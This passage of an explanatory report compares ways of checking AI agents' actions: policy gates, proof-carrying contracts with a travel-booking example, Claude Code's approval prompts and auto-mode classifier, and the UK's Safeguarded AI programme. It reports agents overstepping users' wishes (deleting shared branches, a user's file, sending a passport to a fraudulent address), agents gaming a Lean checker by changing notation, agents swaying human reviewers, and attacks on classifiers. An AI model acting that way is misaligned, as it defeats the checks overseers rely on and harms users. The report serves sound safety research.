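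| Sapien, four models | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 45 of 80 runs | 43 of 80 runs | Denials returned to the agent |
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | Baseline | Reported as maintained | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | No figure | Reported as higher than with information-flow control | No figure |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the test conditions differed. The models differ in age by up to two years, and CaMeL's agents had to coordinate with one another while running no policies. Approvals also take up a person's time, while Sapien's denials take up only the agent's. In Progent's main test, software approved every request for wider permissions, so the results don't show how many tasks agents would complete if a careful person refused some requests. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in that test, and to zero with human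 review.

The table also omits delay. Sapien took 66 to 144 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. It spent most of that time writing the policy. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, the average time rose by about a quarter, from 548 to 679 seconds.

### The least restrictive gate can still be too strict

Companies often apply several policies at once, such as one from head office and another from the team. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine them, called "the least restrictive state satisfying all governing inputs".

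The idea is easiest to see with sets. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the sets of actions that the n policies allow. A gate obeys all of them only if everything it admits belongs to every set. The largest set of actions it can admit is therefore the intersection

A* = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

A gate that admits exactly A* is maximally permissive, because admitting any other action would break a policy. If head office allows payments up to €10,000 and the team allows payments up to €3,000, the combined limit is €3,000. A gate that blocked payments above €2,000 would be stricter than the policies require.

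This removes false rejections that come from combining policies badly, but not those that come from the policies themselves. If someone mistypes the team's limit as €300, the gate rejects the printing firm's €1,850 invoice even though it is still maximally permissive relative to that policy.

Adding policies can only shrink A*. If five departments each add a policy that wrongly excludes 3% of good actions, independently of the others, the policies together reject 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of good actions, even though each department could truthfully report that its own policy rejects very few.

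Tripathi and colleagues report that agents completed 86.9% of tasks in their evaluation and that the gate intervened on 94.8% of policy violations, letting about one in nineteen through. The mathematics determines what the combined policy should allow, but the software still has to recognise violations.

### Do stronger models lose less?

Prudentia provides the clearest evidence that agents can plan within the rules they are given. Telling a GPT-4o agent about the rules lowered the share of tasks it completed without approvals from 50.3% under FIDES to 42.5%, but the same change raised the share from 57.1% to 72.7% with GPT-5. The older model seems to have lacked the ability to plan within the rules.

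CaMeL's results also suggest that stronger models lose less, with exceptions. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 lost about half of the tasks it would otherwise have finished, while GPT-5.5 lost about 15%. But on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 dropped from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, dropped less, from 81.2% to 64.3%.

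A stronger model can find a compliant route only if one exists. It can search a different folder or ask for one approval instead of ten, but it can't change a payment amount under a policy that wrongly forbids the new amount. Stronger models may write better policies, but Sapien doesn't let the policy writer see the data, because hostile text in it could corrupt the policy. Even a very capable writer therefore has to guess whether the database contains "London Luxury" or "London Luxury Hotel".

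## Proof-Carrying Contracts

Sapien's policy writer had to guess what the database contained before the agent looked at it. Proof-Carrying Contracts, a design Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this. The owner states only the conditions that must stay true, such as a spending limit. The agent looks at the latest data, chooses a tool call and proves that it keeps those conditions true. No published design comes closer to a full proof gate on an AI agent's actions.

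### A family hires an agent it can't inspect

In the researchers' main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The agency's agent has an interest in booking a hotel that pays the agency commission, and the family can't see how it makes its choices. The two sides sign a contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- Commitments total at most €2,000, including fees.
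- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. It can affect the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. With each call it must supply a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that software can check. The researchers illustrate the design with a session in which the agent behaves badly:

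| What the agent requests | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays commission | Rejected | The hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere, then rate it again | Accepted | It scores 5, and the second request returns the same score |
| Rate the Aurora | Accepted | It scores 8 |
| Book the Aurora for one night at €900 | Accepted | The rating and the total both comply |
| Send the passport to an address found in an email | Rejected | The address isn't the consulate's |
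| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | Rejected | The job is unfinished |
| Claim the fee after the visa arrives | Accepted | All three nights and the visa are in place |

The Airlock rejects those calls because the agent would have to prove something false. It doesn't detect the agent's bias or recognise the email as a fraud. It also pays the €300 at the end without asking the family, so they can't withhold money for finished work.

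### The obligation for a €900 room

The statement that the agent must prove for a call is the call's obligation. Let v be what the agent can see, and let C(s) mean that state s satisfies every clause. Let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the booking tool's model, the call could take the system from s to s′. Leaving aside changes while the proof is being prepared, the agent must prove that

for all s and s′, if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′).

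The contract must still hold after every outcome the model allows, from every starting point consistent with what the agent knows. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call outside the model would pass automatically, much as the empty safety condition did in Moon and Varshney's test.

For the Aurora, the agent can see that commitments stand at zero. The budget clause therefore requires a proof that the new total is at most €2,000 whatever the hotel replies:

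1. If the hotel refuses the booking, the total stays at 0, and 0 ≤ 2,000.
2. If the hotel accepts, the total becomes 0 + 900 = 900, and 900 ≤ 2,000.

The model allows no other reply, so the budget clause holds. The other clauses are just as quick to prove, because the hotel's rating of 8 is at least 7 and the passport hasn't moved. The researchers' simplified Lean proof is a single line:

```lean
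by intro r; cases r <;> decide
```

It takes an arbitrary reply r, splits it into the possible cases and has the computer work out each one.

Like the payment gate, the Airlock builds the obligation itself, and the agent must not be able to change what the obligation's symbols mean. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited another Lean-based system by changing its notation. Such a change can make the text of a difficult statement express a trivial one.

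Hidden information can make a harmless call impossible to justify. Suppose the Airlock showed the agent only that commitments were at most €1,200. The new total could be as high as €2,100, so the obligation would be false, and the Airlock would reject the room even if the real commitments were only €500.

Contracts may also need a safety margin for changes that happen between calls. The researchers describe an agent that rents cloud computers, where the contract must always leave enough money to shut them down. If b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the running jobs can charge, h the time needed to stop them and B the budget, the clause is

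b + rh ≤ B.

Suppose the budget is €1,000, the bill is €900, one running job costs €20 a minute and shutdown takes up to three minutes. The left side is €960, which is within the budget. A second job at the same rate would raise it to €1,020, so the Airlock would reject that job even if it would have finished within a minute. A better prover couldn't help, because whoever wrote the contract chose the margin.

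### Does this reject fewer good actions than a fixed policy?

A policy engine such as Cedar decides each call by a rule written beforehand, so whoever writes the rule has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could cause harm. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, it is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list all the situations in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash. A cautious rule writer therefore makes the rule stricter than necessary, as with the €600-per-night cap that would have blocked the Aurora.

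The researchers support their case with a short theorem. Call a gate safe if it admits a call only when the call would keep the contract from every starting point that fits the agent's information. For any safe gate,

the gate admits a call ⇒ the call's obligation is true.

This follows from the definitions. The obligation is exactly what a safe gate has to ensure, so no safe gate with the same information can admit a call whose obligation is false. If someone has proved that a fixed policy is safe, an agent can reuse that proof for every call the policy permits. The Airlock would then accept all of those calls and any other call the agent can justify.

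The clauses can be any precise statements, including undecidable ones, because the Airlock only checks proofs and never has to decide whether a clause is true. If a contract's obligations are undecidable, every safe gate that always reaches a verdict on its own must reject some call whose obligation is true. The agent has to justify only the call it has chosen, not its whole strategy.

However, the theorem is about which obligations are true, while the Airlock accepts only those the agent has proved. Late proofs can therefore still cause false rejections. By Pérez-Acle's result about sound rulebooks, a contract about arbitrary programs would also still exclude some safe programs.

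For ordinary budgets, the advantage is also smaller than the comparison with a €600 cap suggests, because a policy that kept a running total would accept the Aurora too. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine can enforce the exact rule if the rule is decidable and someone has worked it out. For the travel contract, their design mainly saves the contract's author from working it out. The design's ability to handle undecidable clauses would matter more for an agent that submits programs, but they don't test such a case.

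### What the expert takes out of the proof

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the travel contract relies on an appointed expert, as the company could for its brochures. Here the expert is an AI model that scores hotels from photos and reviews. Both sides agree to treat its score as the truth, so the agent only has to prove that 8 ≥ 7, not that children would enjoy the Aurora.

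The expert can score a hotel too high or too low. A hotel might write its description to get a high score from the model, while an excellent family hotel with bad photographs might get a 6, and then no proof could get it booked. Keeping the first score stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it happens to get a 7, but it also makes an unfair 6 permanent unless the contract specifies what new evidence would justify another assessment. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples before signing.

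If the expert underrates one suitable hotel in ten, the Airlock will reject those hotels even when the agent finds every proof instantly. The family may hardly notice, since it can stay somewhere else, but a hospital that used an expert to judge whether a patient was deteriorating would have no such alternative.

### Checking a whole plan or a finished answer

The computer scientist Erik Meijer wants the agent to justify its whole plan before it acts. He opened a 2026 conference talk by describing how the coding agent Claude Code had deleted one of his files. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) describes his design. The agent writes its plan as a program that other software can inspect and attaches a proof, and a separate component runs the plan only if the proof passes.

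One example is a plan that reads a file and reports its length. To show that the plan never deletes anything, the proof has to cover whatever the file might contain, because the next step could depend on it. This is easy here because every branch only reports a number. A proof for a travel plan would have to cover every possible price, rating and reply from each hotel, whereas the agent in the Airlock can wait for the reply and justify only its next call.

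Checking the whole plan can prevent the agent from getting stuck halfway, for example with a flight but no hotel. But it can't guarantee a successful trip, because no proof can show that the consulate will grant the visa. Meijer also accepts that everyday words such as "safe" don't specify a mathematical condition to prove.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the AI's answer instead. In this scheme, proof-carrying output, a named authority publishes a decidable rule φ, and an answer y to an input x complies exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. For example, a tax office could publish the rules for calculating a tax bill. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user has independent software check the accompanying proof of compliance, then records a cryptographic commitment to it in a ledger that nobody can alter. An auditor can later confirm what the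 user relied on and when.

Because the rules are decidable, a program could check the answer without a supplied proof, so the scheme's main benefit is accountability. It also saves others the work of formalizing the rules, since one authority writes them for everybody. Besides tax, Avni and colleagues built working examples for self-driving cars and recommendations. They leave out free-form prose and don't try to establish whether the inputs are genuine or the published rules are right. Their scheme would therefore be of little use for the honest advice about the restaurant.

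### What an evaluation would have to show

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that their design is safe under stated assumptions and checked the mathematics in Lean. They haven't measured how many tasks agents complete with it or how much effort the proofs take. They say an evaluation should test whether contracts capture what people want, using examples that comply with the clauses but would disappoint the client. It should also measure how long agents spend finding proofs and how many requests expire before a proof is found. It has to count the effort of writing the contract, and it should compare the design with other safeguards on the same tasks.

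Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, define measures that such an evaluation could use. Let g be the share of proposed actions that break the policy, m the share that comply but fail to get a certificate, and u the share that break the policy and get one anyway. The share that can run is then

y = 1 − g − m + u.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 break the policy. A sound gate stops all 100, along with 45 of the 900 that comply. Then g is 10%, m is 4.5%, u is zero and y is 85.5%. If all 900 compliant actions would have been beneficial, the false rejection rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

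All these figures depend on what the agent chooses to propose. An agent that learned to avoid hotels that are hard to justify would improve its figures while booking worse trips. Evaluators would therefore also need to ask the family how good the trip was, and compare it with one that an ungated agent arranged.

### How cheap proofs have become

In May 2026, proving software correct still looked like a serious obstacle. The VeriContest benchmark gives AI models working Rust programs and formal specifications for about a thousand programming-contest problems, and tests whether the models can prove that each program meets its specification. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt.

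In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived 1,325 theorems from 1,007 such problems, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The slowest took 70 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which builds verification software. Their test was more generous than the original, in which GPT-5.5 had one attempt in a different proof language. Opus could test drafts and revise its proofs for up to three hours. But when they ran Opus under the original rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one.

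Cheaper models can do much of this work. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the small model GPT-6 Luna and gave Opus only the theorems that Luna failed to prove. This lowered the recorded cost to $0.48 per proof, although the median time rose to 32 minutes, partly because of interruptions. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), better coordination between agents cut costs by up to 30.9% on problems that all the compared systems solved.

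Progress in mathematics has been even more dramatic. OpenAI reported that its models took an average of three hours for each of the 722 results it released in October, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis AI produced in November comes with 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

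A travel agent doesn't need proofs this difficult, since standard software can check most sums and short lists of cases without an AI model. If a more complicated contract required proofs as hard as VeriContest's, ten calls would take about half an hour and cost around $12. That would be acceptable before a software release but annoying when someone is booking a hotel. The agent would also waste time trying to prove calls whose obligations are false. VeriContest contains few such cases because its programs had already passed tests and come with known proofs.

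Privacy can limit which prover an agent may use. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an outside AI service receives whatever information the agent sends it, even if the Airlock controls every tool call. A company could run a prover on its own computers, but such provers are often weaker. *AIProver* (2026) describes one that costs $0.32 per attempt and produced complete proofs for 36.7% of the problems from mathematical research it was tested on.

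The assumption that proofs are easy to check also holds less well for very long proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such proofs, recounts an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gate would have to limit proof size, and could then reject a good action because its proof was too long.

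### What cheap proofs don't fix

A free and perfect prover would still fail whenever the formal statement is wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A prover could search forever without finding a proof, even though the intended theorem is true. If a contract contained a mistake like this, the Airlock would reject good calls, and the agent and the family might not understand why.

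Writing the statement can be a large job. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem when its statement was formalized, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that the standard library lacks. For *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026), mathematicians with experience in Lean wrote and audited 341 statements before AI models tried to prove them. Contracts about hotels need far fewer definitions, but their terms are less precise than mathematical ones. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a plain description in 48% of cases. Newer models probably do better. But a benchmark has known correct answers to check their specifications against, while a family has to work out for itself whether the contract matches what it wants.

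A contract can also lack a fact when the agent needs it. Suppose the Aurora promises to hold a room until noon on Friday, but the visa arrives that evening. The hotel is still holding the room, but the agent can prove only that the promise lasted until noon. It therefore can't show that the trip is ready, and the Airlock withholds the €300. The contract could accept any past confirmation instead, but then the agency would get paid even if the hotel had cancelled. An agent could avoid both problems by asking the hotel for a new confirmation, if the contract includes a tool for doing so.

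Ciliberto and colleagues want to reduce this work with reusable modules. A payment module would combine the tool, the model of its effects and the proofs about it, and list who is responsible for each assumption. Specialists could check a payment provider's terms once for thousands of customers. If the provider changed its fees, they could trace which contracts depended on the old ones. AI systems could also draft clauses and look for outcomes that comply with the contract but make no sense. Each customer would still have to choose the budget, the expert and the acceptable hotels.

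The design could also win customers, because it lets people hire agents they have no reason to trust. The family gets limits that the agency's agent can't break, and the agency gets paid without depending on the family's goodwill. An ungated competitor can't offer either assurance. But a family that uses its own assistant and has never had a problem with it would gain less from the contract and still have to write it.

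## Human approval and automatic review in Claude Code

Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested their contracts on people who could turn the proofs off. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, have been able to turn off a different check, which requires a person to approve each action. In 2026 Anthropic released figures on what those users chose, along with the largest published experiment on how well people review an AI agent's actions.

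Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from testing a program to deleting a database.

### Approve, isolate or switch off

According to Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent at the time asked by default for approval before every file edit and shell command, so a developer couldn't start a long task and walk away.

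Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares the two main alternatives for developers who disliked the approval prompts. They could run the agent's tools in a sandbox, which limits the damage a bad command can do. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Or they could turn the prompts off by starting the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which takes no effort but offers no protection.

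Many developers also kept the approval prompts but weakened them by adding rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some rules are narrow, such as one that allows a single testing command. Others allow any Python program, which lets the agent do nearly everything a shell command can do without asking for approval.

### A quarter of sessions began without the gate

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't establish that. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would still approve 99.9% of commands.

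Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions in June started with approval prompts turned off, through a setting with "dangerously" in its name. This is the most direct evidence available that people abandon a safety check that keeps interrupting them, because these users kept the same agent and removed only the check. When customers switch to another product, price and quality may explain the move just as well.

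An unknown share of those sessions probably ran in isolated environments, the only place Anthropic advises developers to skip prompts. The figure also counts sessions rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Weaker forms of opting out were even more common. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. About 48% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run practically anything.

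Opting out is also more common among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. People who turn off approval prompts may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would produce a similar difference even if nobody changed their habits.

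These users were leaving to avoid the delay and the demand on their attention. False rejections weren't the reason, because a prompt only holds a good action until the user approves it. A proof gate that sent every unproved action to its owner would impose the same burden, even if the owner approved all the good ones.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

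Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
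| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of this table shows that the testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier also caught. Adding the testers as a backup to the classifier would therefore have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This resembles the alert fatigue of clinicians who dismiss repeated drug warnings. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If the timing wasn't random, people who clicked through prompts fastest may have seen the most prompts before the dangerous one, which would exaggerate the decline.

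Developers working on their own company's code might be more careful than the testers, who didn't own the files and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the testers knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Working developers could reject well over the testers' 13.6%, but they would have to reject several times that share to match the classifier.

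Every command planted in the experiment was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands the tested classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions points in the same direction but is weaker evidence. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June that the company's safety software had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ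 even if the risk were equal.

### People argue with plans

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. It first reads the project and runs commands to explore it. The user can then approve the plan or send it back with comments. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single prompts.

The same people who approve nearly every command therefore do engage with a proposal when it covers a whole task, is written in plain language and arrives at a natural pause in the work. This is encouraging for a gate that sends its owner a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

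It doesn't show that people notice danger in plans. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or forgets a feature, and asking for another draft takes little effort. The study with the planted commands had no matching test in which a plan contained one dangerous step. Plans may also contain more to object to, since a developer could disagree with any step of a twenty-step plan.

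A later experiment gives a reason for caution about weighty decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in measuring cause and effect to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The specialists had to make four choices, each between two defensible methods. For each choice, the agent made the best honest case for a method picked by coin flip. The specialists chose that method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

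Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the specialists might have resisted a dangerous suggestion. But they were experts making a few consequential decisions, and a coin flip settled most of them. If a proof gate rejects an action and the agent argues for it to a reviewer, the reviewer's approval may reflect how persuasive the agent is.

### How the automatic reviewer works

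On August 14, Anthropic began replacing most of the prompts with the classifier for subscribers on its individual and team plans. The company calls this auto mode. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, and the engineering account from March explain how it handles an action:

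1. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. Reading a project file, for example, usually needs no review, and an action that the user has banned by rule never runs.
2. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the same case again, this time reasoning through it step by step, and may change the verdict.
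4. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, automatic review resumes.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The experiment with the specialists illustrates this danger.

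In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program. Some exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed branches on the server and tried to delete them. The classifier is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

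In March, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the underlying miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

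In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A proof gate would also have to determine whether the user had agreed, so its specification would have to define what counts as consent.

Even a rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Usually the agent only has to try again after a block, but this would be a serious problem if each block ended the session. The software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block, whether rightful or wrongful.

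Returning to human approval works only if a person is there to give it. When Claude Code runs with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it. This is safer than letting the action through after a time limit, as the pharmacy software in Shanghai did, but the work may stay unfinished until somebody looks at it.

Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted to a project). The company attributes this to longer uninterrupted work. But developers weren't assigned to auto mode at random, and the most productive or enthusiastic ones may have adopted it first. The count also doesn't measure how large or useful each pull request was. Still, some real increase is plausible, because Anthropic's customers had been switching prompts off for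 months to gain this kind of speed.

### What outside tests found

All the figures so far on the classifier come from the company that sells it. Outside tests have produced worse results, although none of them reproduces ordinary use.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the March version of auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk of an action unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, and its classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed. The researchers stress that their tasks differ from normal work, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, but they do show that a classifier's error rates can change greatly with the type of work.

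*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job would cause harm. When the agent ran without any approval system, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm and 57.4% were completed safely. With auto mode, those shares fell to 14.8% and 44.0%. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of a separate set of harmless tasks.

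By these numbers, auto mode prevented harm in about 5 of every 100 tasks, but the agent safely completed about 13 fewer, which would leave most users worse off. However, Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. They also ran auto mode in Claude Code and the comparison without approval in different software, which could explain part of the drop in safely completed tasks. Their result suggests that the design alone doesn't guarantee good performance.

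Anthropic paid for two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic's improvements then cut the share of missed attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Nearly all of this resistance comes from the models rather than the classifier, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with approval prompts off and no classifier.

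Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about attacks on agents, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation before relying on it.

### A cheaper rival to the proof gate

A company that wants more safety than an ungated agent offers can use a classifier instead of a proof gate. A classifier needs no formal specification or world model, and it works from the first day. Anthropic doesn't charge its subscribers for the extra computing.

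The classifier can also consider rules that a formal language can't express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English and estimated that its built-in permission rules could enforce only 16.6% of them. A check against human judgement suggested that even this estimate was too high. The permission rules can't express "Never commit secrets", for example, because it depends on a file's contents rather than its location. A classifier can read both the rule and the proposed changes to the file, though it may misjudge them.

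Permission is also hard to capture in fixed rules. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against such rules. It raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the system's list of approved recipients didn't reflect this. A proof gate makes the same kind of false rejection when it lacks a premise. A classifier that reads the user's messages could avoid many of these errors.

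To compete, a proof gate has to be worth its additional false rejections. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 good actions and 10 harmful ones. At the rates Anthropic published in March, the classifier blocks 40 of the good actions and lets through 1.7 of the harmful ones on average. Suppose a proof gate stops all 10 harmful actions but rejects 5% of the good ones, or 500. If H is the average damage from a harmful action and c is the cost of a false rejection, the proof gate does better only when

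1.7 × H > 460 × c.

If each false rejection wastes €2 of someone's time, the average harmful action has to cost more than about €540 for the rejections to be worthwhile. Overwriting a draft costs less than that, while deleting a company's customer records costs far more. Including the work of writing the specification would raise the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the specification covers every harmful action.

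It also assumes that the classifier's miss rate stays at 17%. That figure is an average over a particular collection of actions, and Ji and colleagues measured a rate almost five times as high on a different collection. An agent trying to cause harm would produce yet another collection, probably one nobody had tested. The clearest advantage of a proof is that a sound gate's guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions. The gate's false rejection rate can still change with the work, but a false rejection delays work without letting a harmful action through.

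Claude Code already combines the two approaches in a simple way. If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning not to send its changes to the shared server, the classifier blocks pushes as long as that message remains in the conversation. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the instruction, so Anthropic's documentation recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs "a hard guarantee". Such a rule is far less expressive than a proof, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

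Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. This advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which people approved 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to study each action, as is the case when people review plans. Anthropic hasn't published a test of human review under those conditions.

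## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, a proof gate needs a specification and a world model, and someone has to fund that work long before the gate brings any financial return. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million over four years to some of this work through its Safeguarded AI programme (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). The programme aimed to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could compete with AI without them.

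### The argument for proof

The idea goes back to Tegmark and Omohundro, who called provable safety the only path to guaranteed control of very powerful AI. They reasoned that a hostile, highly capable AI would probably find any weakness in its restraints, including those human testers had missed, but that it could not prove a false theorem, however intelligent it became.

They expected people to deploy mostly verified code rather than neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. They compared a legal requirement for proofs to drug approval, where a company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

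The argument is strongest for systems that face a capable attacker. It doesn't show that every action without a proof is dangerous, since the Linux verifier has rejected many safe programs.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, loosened the scheme in 2024 and called the result "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can still be a neural network that nobody understands.

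This framework rejects some harmless actions by design. The world model should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few, and a specification may be stricter than safety requires. Both choices protect people when knowledge is incomplete.

### A gatekeeper for the power grid

David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, became the ARIA programme's first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" for defined uses such as balancing power grids and planning clinical trials. It would work roughly as follows:

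1. AI models help experts write a world model and a specification, and people review every change.
2. Developers train an AI controller for one job, such as deciding when a battery should buy or sell electricity.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller's probability of causing harm stays below a set limit in every starting condition the model allows.
4. The operator deploys the controller only if a small checker accepts the proof.

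One sample specification required that

P(someone is harmed with the AI, but would not be if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

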